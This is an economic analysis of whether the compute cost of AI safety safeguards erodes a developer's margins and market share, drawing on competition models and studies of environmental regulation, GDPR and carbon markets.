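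When products differ, we can calculate the effect with a model based on the work of the economist Harold Hotelling. Suppose two developers share a market in which everyone buys from one or the other. Customers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay a premium of *t* for the first developer's model to those who would pay the same premium for the second's. If the developers have equal costs, each charges its unit cost plus *t* and gets half the market. If the careful developer's unit cost is higher by *g*, its market share falls by *g* / (6*t*).

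With unit costs of 44 and 40 again, *g* is 4. The safeguard's effect on the careful developer then depends on *t*, which measures how much customers care about the differences between models. If *t* is 40, the developer keeps 48% of the market and loses about 7% of its profit. If *t* is 2, it keeps only 17% of the market and loses almost 90% of its profit. Once *t* falls to 1.33, it sells nothing.

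Anthropic's price list suggests that many customers will pay much more for a better model. Sacra gives the price of a million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. If serving costs are two-thirds of the price, passing on a 20% overhead on those costs in full would raise the price by about 13%, far less than the 150% premium for Fable over Opus. But customers who pay extra for a better model might still refuse to pay extra for an equally good one from a more careful developer.

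Quality leads also tend to be short. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them when a new release changes which model is better at a task. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports from the filing that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term contract. Customers are therefore often free to switch. A careful developer is fairly well protected while its model is clearly the best for a task, but more exposed once a rival catches up.

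Investors can also weaken the link between cost and price. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that lenders are funding the difference. How long a developer can hold its price then depends on its funding as well as its costs. A well-funded careful developer can cover the gap between its costs and its price for years, while a poorly funded one may have to raise its price even if its costs are lower.

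### How much of the cost reaches customers?

In the Cournot example, the price rises by 1 when one firm's cost rises by 4, a pass-through of 25%. When all three firms' costs rise by 4, the price rises by 3, or 75%. In the Hotelling example, the developer with the safeguard passes on more than the single Cournot firm does, raising its price by two-thirds of the cost gap, and its rival raises its own price by a third of the gap. If both developers had the same extra cost, they would pass on all of it, because no customer in that model can leave the market.

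E. Glen Weyl and Michal Fabinger set out the general theory in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (2013). When no firm is large enough to influence the price, pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price changes:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. When demand elasticity is close to zero, buyers hardly react to price and pay nearly all of a cost increase. If buyers react three times as strongly as sellers, buyers pay a quarter of it.

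When a firm has power over its prices, the share of a cost increase it passes on also depends on the shape of demand. A single seller with a straight-line demand curve and a constant unit cost passes on half of an increase. If demand instead has an elasticity of 3 at every price, the seller charges 1.5 times its unit cost, so an extra dollar of cost adds $1.50 to the price, a pass-through of 150%.

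A seller can pass most of a cost on to its customers and still lose profit. A single seller has already chosen its most profitable price, so raising it slightly adds almost no profit. The seller therefore loses roughly the extra cost multiplied by the number of units it sells, however much of that cost it passes on. Firms are better protected when their rivals have the same extra cost, because they can all raise prices without losing customers to one another.

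Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant studied a real case of this in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014). Power companies in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and permit prices change over time. Fabra and Reguant used detailed data on companies' bids in the Spanish electricity market and found that almost all of the permit cost reached electricity prices. Demand for electricity barely responds to price in the short run, and companies can change their bids often at little expense.

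AI developers would probably recover less of the cost of a voluntary safeguard. The permit scheme raised costs for every fossil-fuel plant, including those whose bids often set the market price. A developer that adopts a safeguard alone is more like a plant with unusually high emissions. It benefits from a higher market price only to the extent that the price-setting firm's costs also rise. AI customers can also switch models or use fewer tokens more easily than a household can do without electricity.

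How developers charge affects how quickly they can pass on a cost. Anthropic made 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based sales, where it could add the cost of a safeguard to the price per token. The remaining 21% came from subscriptions, which have no price per token to raise. Large buyers may also resist an increase. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, which gives them some power to negotiate.

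### When chips are scarce

All these calculations assume that a developer can buy more compute at its usual price. If its chips are fully occupied and it can't get more, running a safeguard means giving up other work those chips would have done.

Suppose OpenAI had faced this limit in the GPT-5 period. With a new 20% overhead on all inference, the same chips could have produced 83% as many answers (1/1.2). At unchanged prices, revenue would have fallen from $6 billion to $5 billion while inference costs stayed at $4 billion. Gross profit would have fallen from $2 billion to $1 billion, compared with $1.2 billion if OpenAI could have bought the extra compute. The gross margin would have been 20% in both cases, so it wouldn't show the $200 million difference in profit.

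Scarcity makes a bigger difference to a developer with high margins. Suppose a developer earns $100 from answers that cost $30 to produce. If chips are plentiful, a 20% overhead costs it $6. If its number of chips is fixed, it loses $16.70 of revenue and saves nothing. When *s* is low, extra compute adds little expense, but each lost answer would have been very profitable.

A developer should lose no more than those figures, because it can choose which requests to give up. It might tighten limits for free users first, or raise prices so that it loses only the least valuable requests. If all developers are short of chips and all run the safeguard, they can serve fewer requests in total and prices should rise, which would shift part of the cost to customers.

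A developer could also take the compute from research. Sevilla and colleagues put inference at about 40% of OpenAI's compute. A 20% overhead on inference would use 8% of the total, and taking all of that from the other 60% would cut research compute by about 13%. If progress were proportional to compute, work planned for six months would take almost seven. The delay could be shorter, since researchers would presumably drop their least promising experiments first. But when most revenue comes from models under six months old, even a few weeks' delay could reduce sales more than a slightly higher price would.

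A developer can often find more chips, but only at a premium. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill, and said in its filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It didn't give the premium, but if it were 50%, a 20% overhead that Anthropic met entirely with short-term compute would cost as much as a 30% overhead at the long-term price.

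The overhead can add little cost when demand is weak. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its main infrastructure contracts, by value. If it had reserved more capacity than its customers wanted, it could run safeguards on the idle chips at almost no extra cost. Even in a busy year, some checks could run during quiet hours. A review of old conversations for signs of misuse can wait until night, but a classifier that blocks dangerous answers has to run before the user sees them.

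### Conditions under which the overhead matters

A developer is most likely to lose margin or market share when several of these conditions hold together:

- The safeguard covers most of its inference and adds something like 20% to compute, rather than 1%.
- Serving compute takes a large share of revenue, as it does for a service with many free users.
- Its rivals have no similar cost, so the market price stays low.
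- The cost gap is large compared with the profit on each query.
- Customers can easily switch to a model that is about as good for their purposes.
- Its chips are fully occupied, and the safeguard displaces profitable sales or important research.

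## Have regulatory costs shifted market share between firms?

American manufacturers spend little on pollution control relative to their sales. In 2005, running pollution controls cost them $20.7 billion, or about 0.44% of the value of the goods they shipped, according to a U.S. Census Bureau survey of roughly 20,000 plants. The Environmental Protection Agency's page *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* lists no later survey and also puts the 1994 figure below 1%.

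Heavy industry spent more. The World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*, which uses the same data, gives a figure of roughly 3% for the ten industries with the highest abatement costs. The last column of the table shows the safety overhead that would take the same share of an AI developer's revenue. It assumes the developer spends two-thirds of its revenue on serving compute, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in late 2025.

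| Industry | Abatement operating costs, as a share of shipments | Equivalent AI safety overhead |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 0.44% | 0.7% |
| Machinery | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| Glass, cement and other mineral products | 0.61% | 0.9% |
| Petroleum and coal products | 0.79% | 1.2% |
| Chemicals | 0.86% | 1.3% |
| Paper | 1.10% | 1.7% |
| Primary metals | 1.14% | 1.7% |
| Ten industries with the highest abatement costs | About 3% | About 4.5% |

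A 1% overhead is therefore within the range that manufacturers paid. A 20% overhead on all inference would take about 13% of this developer's revenue, more than four times the share that pollution control took in the ten highest-cost industries. So research on pollution control is a better guide to small overheads than to large ones.

Much of the factories' abatement spending recurs as they produce. Energy and materials made up 41% of abatement operating costs in 2005, compared with 14% for equipment depreciation. Labour and outside contractors accounted for the rest, and some of that also grows with output. Operating costs exclude purchases of abatement equipment, which made up about 5% of manufacturers' new capital spending overall and 16% in petroleum and coal products.

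Plant managers reported these costs, and EPA acknowledges that the survey may not capture them accurately. A manager can look up the electricity bill for a scrubber but may find it harder to estimate how much output the plant lost by changing its production process.

### Air-quality rules and factory productivity

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) looked for those hidden costs in nearly 1.2 million observations of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1993. Their paper, *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, measured total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

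Each year, every US county either meets or fails a federal Clean Air Act standard for each of several pollutants. Plants that emit a pollutant face stricter rules in counties that fail its standard than in counties that meet it. As counties moved in and out of compliance, the researchers could therefore compare polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same county, and with plants in the same industry elsewhere.

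Among polluting plants that stayed open, the stricter rules were associated with a 2.6% fall in productivity. This probably understates the loss. The data recorded sales in dollars, so a plant that raised its prices looked more productive than it was, and the worst-affected plants may have closed and dropped out of the data. Correcting for prices raises the estimate to about 4.0%, and correcting for closures as well raises it to 4.8%. A 4.8% loss amounts to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

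A plant that produces 4.8% less from the same inputs has a unit cost about 5% higher. In the earlier Cournot example with three firms, a firm whose unit cost was 5% higher than the others' would sell 10% less.

A modest average cost can be severe for firms in particular industries. Productivity fell by about 17% in organic chemicals and 6.3% in nonferrous metals, but rose by 2.5% in pulp and paper. In most other industries the change was small and statistically insignificant.

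The stricter rules also made heavily polluting plants about 10% more likely to close, adding roughly 0.4 percentage points to a typical closure rate of about 3.7% of plants a year. Closures were most common among the least productive tenth of plants in each industry, at 9.2% a year, so the extra cost may have closed plants that were already struggling.

Greenstone and colleagues measured productivity rather than market share, but they cite earlier studies that linked the same county designations to lower shipments, investment and employment, which are closer to a loss of market share.

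Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that environmental rules reduce productivity and employment only slightly, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. This is compatible with the 4.8% figure, which applies to heavy polluters under the stricter rules rather than to manufacturing as a whole.

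### Why concrete plants could raise their prices

Ready-mixed concrete shows how firms can recover most of a cost by raising prices. Census data for this industry include physical quantities, so Greenstone and colleagues could separate prices from output. Plants under the stricter rules charged 2.7% more. Their physical productivity fell by an estimated 3.3%, though this is too imprecise to rule out no change. Their productivity measured in dollars barely changed.

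Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with others nearby, many of which are under the same rules. When one plant's costs rise, so do its rivals', and they can all charge more. Manufacturers in general recovered less of their added costs through higher prices. Across 459 industries, prices rose by about 0.35% for each 1% fall in productivity, whatever its cause.

### Cement and the cost of entry

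A regulation can also increase the profits of the firms it applies to. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, found this in the US Portland cement industry. Cement, the powder that binds concrete, is heavy and cheap, so most of it is sold close to the plant, and a typical regional market has only a few producers.

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required existing cement plants to obtain operating permits and monitor their emissions. New plants also had to go through a demanding environmental certification before opening. The government took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so the amendments did not directly raise the cost of making a tonne of cement in the period Ryan studied.

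Ryan collected data on the industry for 1980 to 1999 and built a model in which firms decide whether to enter a market, how much capacity to build, how much to produce and when to leave. He estimated the costs that would explain what firms did before and after 1990. The average cost of entering a market, including building the plant, rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. Production costs did not change significantly. Fifteen plants entered the industry in the years before the amendments and only four in the years after.

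He then simulated an average-sized market that starts with two established firms and has room for two more. With the higher entry cost, the market had four active firms 40% less often. Prices were about 1.4% higher, the established firms' combined profits were 4.2% higher, and the largest firm gained 6%, or about $33 million. The industry estimates that a permit costs $5 million to $10 million, so a large producer could pay for its own and still gain overall.

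In the Cournot example, two established firms each have a unit cost of 40, and a third firm is considering entry. If it stays out, the established firms earn 400 each. If it enters, each of the three earns 225, before the newcomer's entry cost. An entry cost of 200 leaves the newcomer a profit of 25, so it enters. If certification raises that cost by 22%, to 244, the newcomer would lose money by entering, so it stays out and the established firms continue to earn 400 each.

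The estimated gain of $33 million has a standard error of $19 million, so the true gain could be close to zero. Ryan also compared the whole industry before and after 1990, so anything else that discouraged new plants at that time could have raised his estimate of entry costs. This may have happened, because industry sources put the cost of the new certification at only $5 million to $10 million per plant, far less than the $40 million increase he estimated.

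The established firms did not have to be cleaner than the newcomers to benefit. They only had to be there first.

### A carbon price in the same industry

A price on carbon dioxide would work differently, because a cement plant would pay for every tonne it emits. If a kiln emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement and a permit to emit one tonne costs $20, permits would add $16 to the cost of each tonne of cement, about 21% of the 1998 price of $76. Both new and established plants would pay this, and a plant could reduce its bill by producing less.

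Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Ryan extended the cement model to this kind of policy in work published in 2016. Ryan explains that tradable permits can achieve a given cut in pollution at the lowest cost within an industry, but may also worsen market power. A local cement market with only a few producers already has lower output and higher prices than a competitive one, and a cost on every tonne reduces output further.

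A carbon price is more like a recurring safety overhead than certification is, because the cost rises with each unit sold. But a carbon price applies to every domestic producer, so a cement plant would lose sales mainly to imports that aren't charged. Ryan notes that few regions have the infrastructure and geography to use imports profitably. In AI, every customer may have access to a rival without the safeguard.

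### Europe's data protection law

The closest digital comparison is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires firms to protect personal data, keep records of how they use it and respond when people ask to see or delete their data. Some of this work grows with the amount of data a firm holds.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied 37,304 customers of a large cloud-computing provider, about half of them in the EU. They compared firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry that used only American ones and had similar levels of cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR came into force. Two years afterwards, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than they would have if the trends had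 stayed similar.

Computation fell even though the law mainly regulates data, because firms use data and computation together. A retailer with fewer customer records has less to analyse, and it can't replace the missing records with more processing.

The researchers converted these changes into a cost by estimating how each industry combines data with computation, then calculating how much more expensive data must have become to explain the shift in what firms used. On average, the law raised the variable cost of data by 22%, with increases of 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers.

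The effect on total costs was much smaller:

- Data accounted for only 23% of what firms spent on data and computation together, so the combined cost of the two rose by 3.9% on average.
- Data and computation made up about 12% of a typical software firm's costs, so its total variable production costs rose by about 0.6%.
- Manufacturers use less of both, and their costs rose by less than 0.1%.

An AI developer that spends two-thirds of its revenue on serving compute has much less protection from this kind of dilution.

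The study also provides only indirect evidence on market share. Demirer and colleagues left out multinational firms, and many of the European and American firms they compared probably weren't competing for the same customers. A fall in the data stored with one provider could mean that firms moved their data elsewhere. The researchers checked for this by looking separately at firms that used a single cloud provider and at start-ups, which tend to keep everything in the cloud, and found similar results.

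### Did the GDPR favour large firms?

Other research on the GDPR looks more directly at which firms gained and lost. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with technology for advertising and other purposes. Demirer and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the law increased market concentration in advertising, meaning that the largest suppliers gained market share. They also cite a 2021 study by Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, which found that the law drove some apps out of the market and discouraged developers from making new ones.

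A fixed cost could explain both results. If an app developer has to spend €10,000 on legal advice and new privacy settings, the cost is €1 per user for an app with 10,000 users and one cent per user for an app with a million. The small app may close while the large one survives, even if the small one collects far less data. Large suppliers may also have gained from their reputation, if websites preferred well-known suppliers when they became more worried about breaking the law.

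Costs that grow with use can favour large firms too. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms but only 14% for the largest fifth, perhaps because large firms have more resources for complying with the law. For a typical software firm, that gap of 15 percentage points comes to only about 0.4% of total costs. That seems too small to drive many firms out of business, so fixed costs or customers' choices probably explain more of the exits. The gap could have mattered more to advertising companies, which depend more heavily on data.

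A small AI developer could face a similar disadvantage, because a company with few engineers may take longer to build a cheaper check.

### Per-unit costs and fixed costs

Which firms lose market share depends partly on the kind of cost. A firm of any size tends to sell less if it bears a per-unit cost that its competitors don't. The air-quality rules imposed mostly per-unit costs. Greenstone and colleagues assume in their model that the labour and equipment needed for compliance grow with the size of the plant, and the large share of abatement spending that goes on energy and materials supports this. The GDPR also imposed a per-unit cost by making data more expensive.

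Fixed costs mainly affect whether firms enter or leave a market, and they burden small firms most. Certifying new cement plants is the clearest example, and legal work for a small app is probably another.

Many rules impose both kinds of cost. Under the Clean Air Act, a new or expanding plant in a county that fails a standard has to install the cleanest available equipment regardless of expense, and find another source in the county to cut its emissions to compensate. These requirements make entry and expansion more expensive, and running the equipment raises the cost of each unit. The GDPR likewise requires some firms to appoint a data protection officer, whose salary might not depend on how much data the firm holds. These firms also have to handle requests, which increase as they gain customers.

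AI safety spending also includes both fixed costs and costs that grow with use. A law requiring every developer to test as much as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 would give large developers, even those that had tested very little, an advantage over small ones. A law requiring a classifier on every answer would give them a much smaller advantage.

Evidence that the GDPR or the cement rules helped large firms therefore mainly shows that size protects a firm from fixed costs. It doesn't show that a careful AI developer can afford a high cost per query.

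### What carries over to one AI developer

In the studies of per-unit costs, factories that faced stricter rules than others became less productive and closed slightly more often. We should expect an effect in the same direction when an AI developer takes on a cost that its rivals avoid. The pollution studies also suggest that firms can usually survive a cost of about 1% of revenue, although the losses in organic chemicals show that the average can be misleading.

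Estimates of how much of their costs firms recovered through higher prices apply less well to AI developers. Concrete plants could charge more because many of their competitors had the same cost, but an AI developer that acts alone cannot count on this. The share of costs that concrete plants recovered is closer to an upper limit for such a developer than a forecast.

A cost gap could also reduce an AI developer's sales faster than a factory's. A cement plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars and lasts for decades, so market shares change slowly. Greenstone and colleagues could still detect the effect of a county's designation on productivity two years later. A software company that buys AI through an API may be able to switch suppliers much sooner.

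The biggest difference is that many AI developers choose their own safeguards. If a developer with high margins or loyal customers adopts an expensive safeguard and keeps its market share, the safeguard may still have reduced its sales, with its other strengths making up for the loss.

Research on voluntary environmental work has run into this problem. Dechezleprêtre, Koźluk and colleagues (2019), in *Do environmental and economic performance go together?*, reviewed studies of individual firms and factories and found that cleaner firms generally earn more. But most of the studies could not establish whether being cleaner caused the higher profits. In one study of Norwegian factories, the link disappeared once the researcher accounted for lasting differences between factories, such as management quality.

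The review's main explanation for the link is that some firms save money by using less energy and fewer materials, which also reduces their pollution. A more efficient AI model could bring a similar saving, but a classifier that screens for weapons requests only adds compute. Another study in the review, covering nearly 500 British and German firms, found that having a formal system for managing environmental impact was associated with better financial results among firms that were already doing well and worse results among weaker ones. This was only a correlation, but it fits the idea that strong firms can bear the same voluntary cost more easily.

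Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found a few studies that measured the causal effect of environmental rules on both pollution and business performance. In these studies, the rules tended to reduce pollution without weakening the firms. But the rules were not very strict, so the result is more relevant to a 1% overhead than to a 20% one.

Finally, a developer could remove an expensive voluntary safeguard, or apply it to fewer queries, before many customers left, so the safeguard's cost might never show up as lost market share.

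## Have regulatory costs made production move elsewhere?

Stricter environmental rules have pushed some production elsewhere, though usually not much. The issue became prominent in the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put firms in the United States and Canada in direct competition with firms in Mexico, where pollution rules were weaker. Taylor recounts in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* that critics pointed to the gap in pollution-control costs and predicted an environmental disaster for Mexico.

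The pollution haven effect requires only that some production or trade moves because of differences in environmental rules. The pollution haven hypothesis, as Dechezleprêtre and Sato define it, is the stronger claim that these differences are the most important influence on where an industry locates. A country with strict rules can lose some steel production to its neighbours and still export a lot of steel because it has good ports or skilled workers. Likewise, a careful AI developer could lose some queries to less guarded rivals and still lead the market. Only the weaker claim has to be true for safeguards to put the developer at a disadvantage.

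### Why early studies found little

Many early studies compared different industries at a single point in time to see whether imports were higher for goods that were expensive to make cleanly. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) makes this comparison to show why it misleads, using data on about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. The 20 industries with the lowest abatement costs spent 0.12% of their value added (roughly, revenue minus the cost of materials) on running pollution controls, and the 20 with the highest spent 4.8%. But net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico were if anything higher for the cleaner industries. Imports from Canada, a rich country with presumably tight rules, were higher for the dirtier goods.

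This pattern probably had little to do with regulation. Canada has natural resources that support polluting industries, while Mexico's advantage was in labour-intensive work that pollutes relatively little. These differences hid any effect of American rules.

Following the same industries over time removes much of the problem, because natural resources change slowly while American abatement costs roughly doubled as a share of value added over the period. The industries whose abatement costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from both countries.

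Another difficulty is that production moving abroad can lower the measured cost of regulation. Suppose an industry has two branches of equal size, one spending 1% of its value added on pollution control and the other 9%. The industry average is 5%, but it falls to 1% if the dirtier branch moves abroad. Measured pollution control costs then fall while imports rise, which looks like the opposite of a pollution haven effect.

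To get around this, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's abatement costs from conditions in the states where it was concentrated, such as incomes and pollution from other industries. These conditions affect how strict a state's rules are but shouldn't directly affect the industry's foreign trade. The new method more than doubled the estimated effect for Mexico and raised the estimate for Canada by half. For an average industry, rising abatement costs added about $14 million a year to net imports from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, or about 10% of the growth in trade with the two countries.

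The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The method failed one standard statistical test of its assumptions, and other versions of it gave estimates for Mexico ranging from about half to twice the main estimate, though all were positive. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists three more studies of American trade that also found that stricter US policy increased net imports.

### Why some industries move more easily

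A factory owner may want to avoid the cost of cutting pollution but find it too expensive to move. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004) tested how much this matters, using data on 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992. On average, higher environmental costs had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on net imports. They then measured three things that make an industry hard to move: the cost of transporting its products, its investment in buildings and other structures, and how much its firms cluster together, which can give them access to skilled workers and shared knowledge.

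Cement had the highest building costs of any industry group and the second-highest transport costs. Book publishing needed few buildings, and office and computing machines were among the cheapest products to transport relative to their value.

When environmental costs rose by one percentage point relative to the cost of materials, net imports rose by about 1.5% of the value of US shipments in highly mobile industries but only 0.2% in the least mobile ones. Building costs explained most of the difference, and they were the only one of the three measures of mobility that remained statistically significant when the researchers included all three.

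The industries with the highest abatement costs also tended to be hard to move. They appeared less sensitive to increases in those costs, but most of this difference disappeared once Ederington and colleagues accounted for mobility. The effects in heavy industry may therefore be small more because a cement plant or a steelworks is hard to move than because costs matter little. The researchers expected the same reasoning to apply to other regulations, such as workplace safety rules.

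### Where the production went

Production can also move within a country, which trade data don't show. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) looked for such moves in 1.75 million observations of American factories between 1967 and 1987. He compared polluting plants in counties that failed a federal air-quality standard with those in counties that met it, as he did in his later productivity study with List and Syverson.

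From 1972 to 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others, or 3.4% of American manufacturing employment. The range of uncertainty runs from about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs. Greenstone also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but these figures are too imprecise to rule out no loss.

The stricter rules also slowed growth among plants that stayed open, by about as much as among all plants together. Production could shift without any factory moving, because a company with plants in two counties could expand the one under the lighter rules.

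Greenstone couldn't tell whether the lost jobs went to other counties or abroad, and any that went to other counties would make the estimate too high. If 100 jobs move from a strict county to a lenient one, the first has 100 fewer and the second 100 more, so the gap between them grows by 200. If all the jobs moved this way, the strict counties would have lost half as many as estimated, and the country as a whole would have lost none.

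*Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) confirms the size of this estimate but places the job losses later. Greenstone had used pollution monitors to work out each county's status before 1978. In those years, the Environmental Protection Agency judged air quality by region, so a clean county could fail because of a dirty neighbour. The 2025 paper uses the official designations instead and finds no clear effect of the 1972 ones on employment in polluting industries. The 1978 designations, the first to apply to individual counties, reduced employment in failing counties by about 525,000 jobs relative to the others.

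One possible reason is that firms had few places to move to before 1978. About two-thirds of counties failed the standard for airborne particles in 1972, compared with 433 of more than 3,000 in 1978. But the rules for new and expanding factories also became stricter at about the same time, and Cropper and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two changes.

Some production went abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared those with more plants under strict air-quality rules to those with fewer. The rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3%. An earlier version of the study, Hanna (2006), estimated that their foreign output rose by 9%. The extra foreign assets were worth only about 0.6% of what multinationals owned in polluting industries in the US. These estimates may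 understate the effect of a nationwide rule, because companies could avoid the strict rules by moving to another American county instead.

The companies did not especially favour developing countries, even though rules there were generally weaker. They also did not start operating in more countries or become more likely to begin a new foreign venture. Large companies accounted for most of the increase. Hanna attributes this to companies using more of their spare capacity abroad, which is much cheaper than building a new factory. This suggests that companies can move production in response to a cost difference most easily when they already have somewhere else to produce.

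### Why Europe's carbon market had little effect

The EU's carbon permit scheme, which raised Spanish electricity prices, makes factories pay for emissions that competitors outside Europe can often make for free. Economists call any resulting shift of emissions to unregulated producers carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for leakage in trade flows, measured both in money and in the carbon emitted to make the goods, and found no evidence that the scheme had caused any.

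Multinationals are a stronger test because they can shift production between existing plants, as Hanna's companies did. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) examined where such companies emitted carbon and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices between countries do not cause emissions to move to the countries with lower prices.

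*Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, however, uses newer OECD data and finds that some leakage occurred. The scheme raised the carbon content of the EU's imports and lowered that of its exports, with a moderate increase in the total.

The effects were small in large part because firms received free permits. Suppose a steelworks emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and a permit for one tonne costs €25. Buying every permit would cost it €2.5 million a year, but if the government gives it 90,000 permits, it pays €250,000.

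In theory, the steelworks still has a reason to cut its output, because it can sell a permit for €25 for each tonne it avoids emitting. But according to Dechezleprêtre and Sato, firms give this potential income less weight when they received the permits for free.

Their review also covers a study by Chan and colleagues of 5,873 firms in ten EU countries between 2001 and 2009. The carbon market was associated with increases of 5% and 8% in power companies' material costs, including fuel, in its first two phases. Cement and steel firms, which got most of their permits for free, had no such increase. Because these firms hardly bore a carbon cost, their staying in Europe is weak evidence of how they would respond to one.

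However, free permits may not be the whole explanation. *The Impact of Climate Policies on Competitiveness*, a slide presentation by the OECD economist Dechezleprêtre, reports that France's carbon tax on industry, which does not rely on permits, had cut emissions by about 5% by 2018 without a significant effect on jobs. This suggests that firms can respond to a moderate carbon cost by cutting emissions instead of moving production, although jobs are only an indirect measure of whether production moved.

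The protection may also weaken. *Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* warns that free permits might no longer be enough to prevent leakage as carbon prices rise.

In a 2017 update of their review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules can affect trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. According to Dechezleprêtre's slides, stricter environmental policies explain 1% to 3% of the changes in manufacturing employment, trade and investment over about 20 years. But this average combines losses for the most polluting firms with gains for cleaner ones. A single AI developer with an expensive safeguard is more like one of the polluting firms than like the whole economy.

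### What moving means for an AI customer

The features that kept heavy industry in place are mostly missing in AI. Sending an answer to another continent costs almost nothing. Data centres are at least as expensive as factories, but a software company can move its production of answers without building one, by sending its queries to a rival developer that already has its own.

The table compares AI customers switching developers with a cement plant relocating, by how long the savings would take to repay the cost of moving. If serving compute costs two-thirds of revenue, as in the earlier examples, a developer that passes on the full cost of a new safeguard raises its prices by about 0.7% when the safeguard adds 1% to serving compute, and by about 13% when it adds 20%. The three customers, whose figures are invented for illustration, can avoid the increase by switching to a rival that has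 kept its old price. The cement plant would avoid a cost equal to the same share of its revenue by moving. It makes a million tonnes a year at the 1998 price of $76 a tonne, and moving costs the $223 million that Ryan estimated for entering a market.

| Who moves | Yearly AI spending or cement revenue | Cost of moving | Time to recover it, 1% overhead | Time to recover it, 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
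| Cement plant | $76 million | $223 million | 440 years | 22 years |
| Small company with one AI supplier | $100,000 | $20,000 | 30 years | 18 months |
| Large company with one AI supplier | $10 million | $500,000 | 7.5 years | 4.5 months |
| Small company that already uses two suppliers | $100,000 | $500 | 9 months | 2 weeks |

For the cement plant, moving is hardly worthwhile even to avoid the larger cost. The AI customers would recover the cost of switching within 18 months if they avoided a 20% overhead, but most would have little reason to switch to avoid a 1% overhead. If the developer passed on only half of the extra cost and accepted a lower margin, the customers' payback times would all double.

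The last row is closest to what Hanna found among multinationals. A company that already has contracts with two developers, and software that works with both, can send more of its queries to the cheaper one without starting a new project. Sacra reported that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI. At these companies, the cost of a safeguard could reduce a developer's share of the work long before any customer closed its account.

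Customers are also less likely to switch developers if they expect the price difference to be brief. Ederington and colleagues point out that a firm with high moving costs has little reason to move for a temporary advantage. In AI, a new model or a cheaper classifier could remove the difference within months, so a customer that would need 18 months to recover its switching costs might sensibly wait. But new models can also make switching cheaper, because a customer that has to test its software on its developer's new model anyway can test a rival's model at the same time for little extra cost.

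Several things could make the real cost of moving higher than in the table:

- **Integration.** A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions, tools and tests to one model. A long-running agent that depends on the details of how that model behaves is harder to move than a program that summarises emails.
- **Approval.** A bank or hospital may need a legal and security review before it sends data to a new supplier, however small the saving.
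- **Contracts.** A customer that has committed to spend a certain amount with one developer saves nothing by leaving early. This protects developers less when, as at Anthropic, much of the revenue comes without a long-term contract.
- **Quality.** If the rival's model makes more mistakes, checking and correcting its work could easily cost more than 13% of the AI bill.

The first three mainly delay a move. If one developer remained 13% more expensive for years, new customers would choose its rivals, and existing ones would leave as their contracts ended. A lead in quality can protect a developer for as long as it lasts.

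Open-weight models give customers another way to avoid safety overhead. A company that runs one itself without filters pays none, but it has to rent or buy chips and keep them in use, which may cost a small company much more than it saves. Paying a specialist host is usually easier, because the host can share its chips among many customers. Switching to such a host can be as simple as switching to another developer, if the model is good enough for the work.

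Rivals also need enough chips to serve customers who want to switch. The companies Hanna studied could expand abroad quickly if their foreign plants had spare capacity. If every AI developer's chips are fully in use, a rival can take on new customers only by raising its prices or turning away other work, and either would slow switching.

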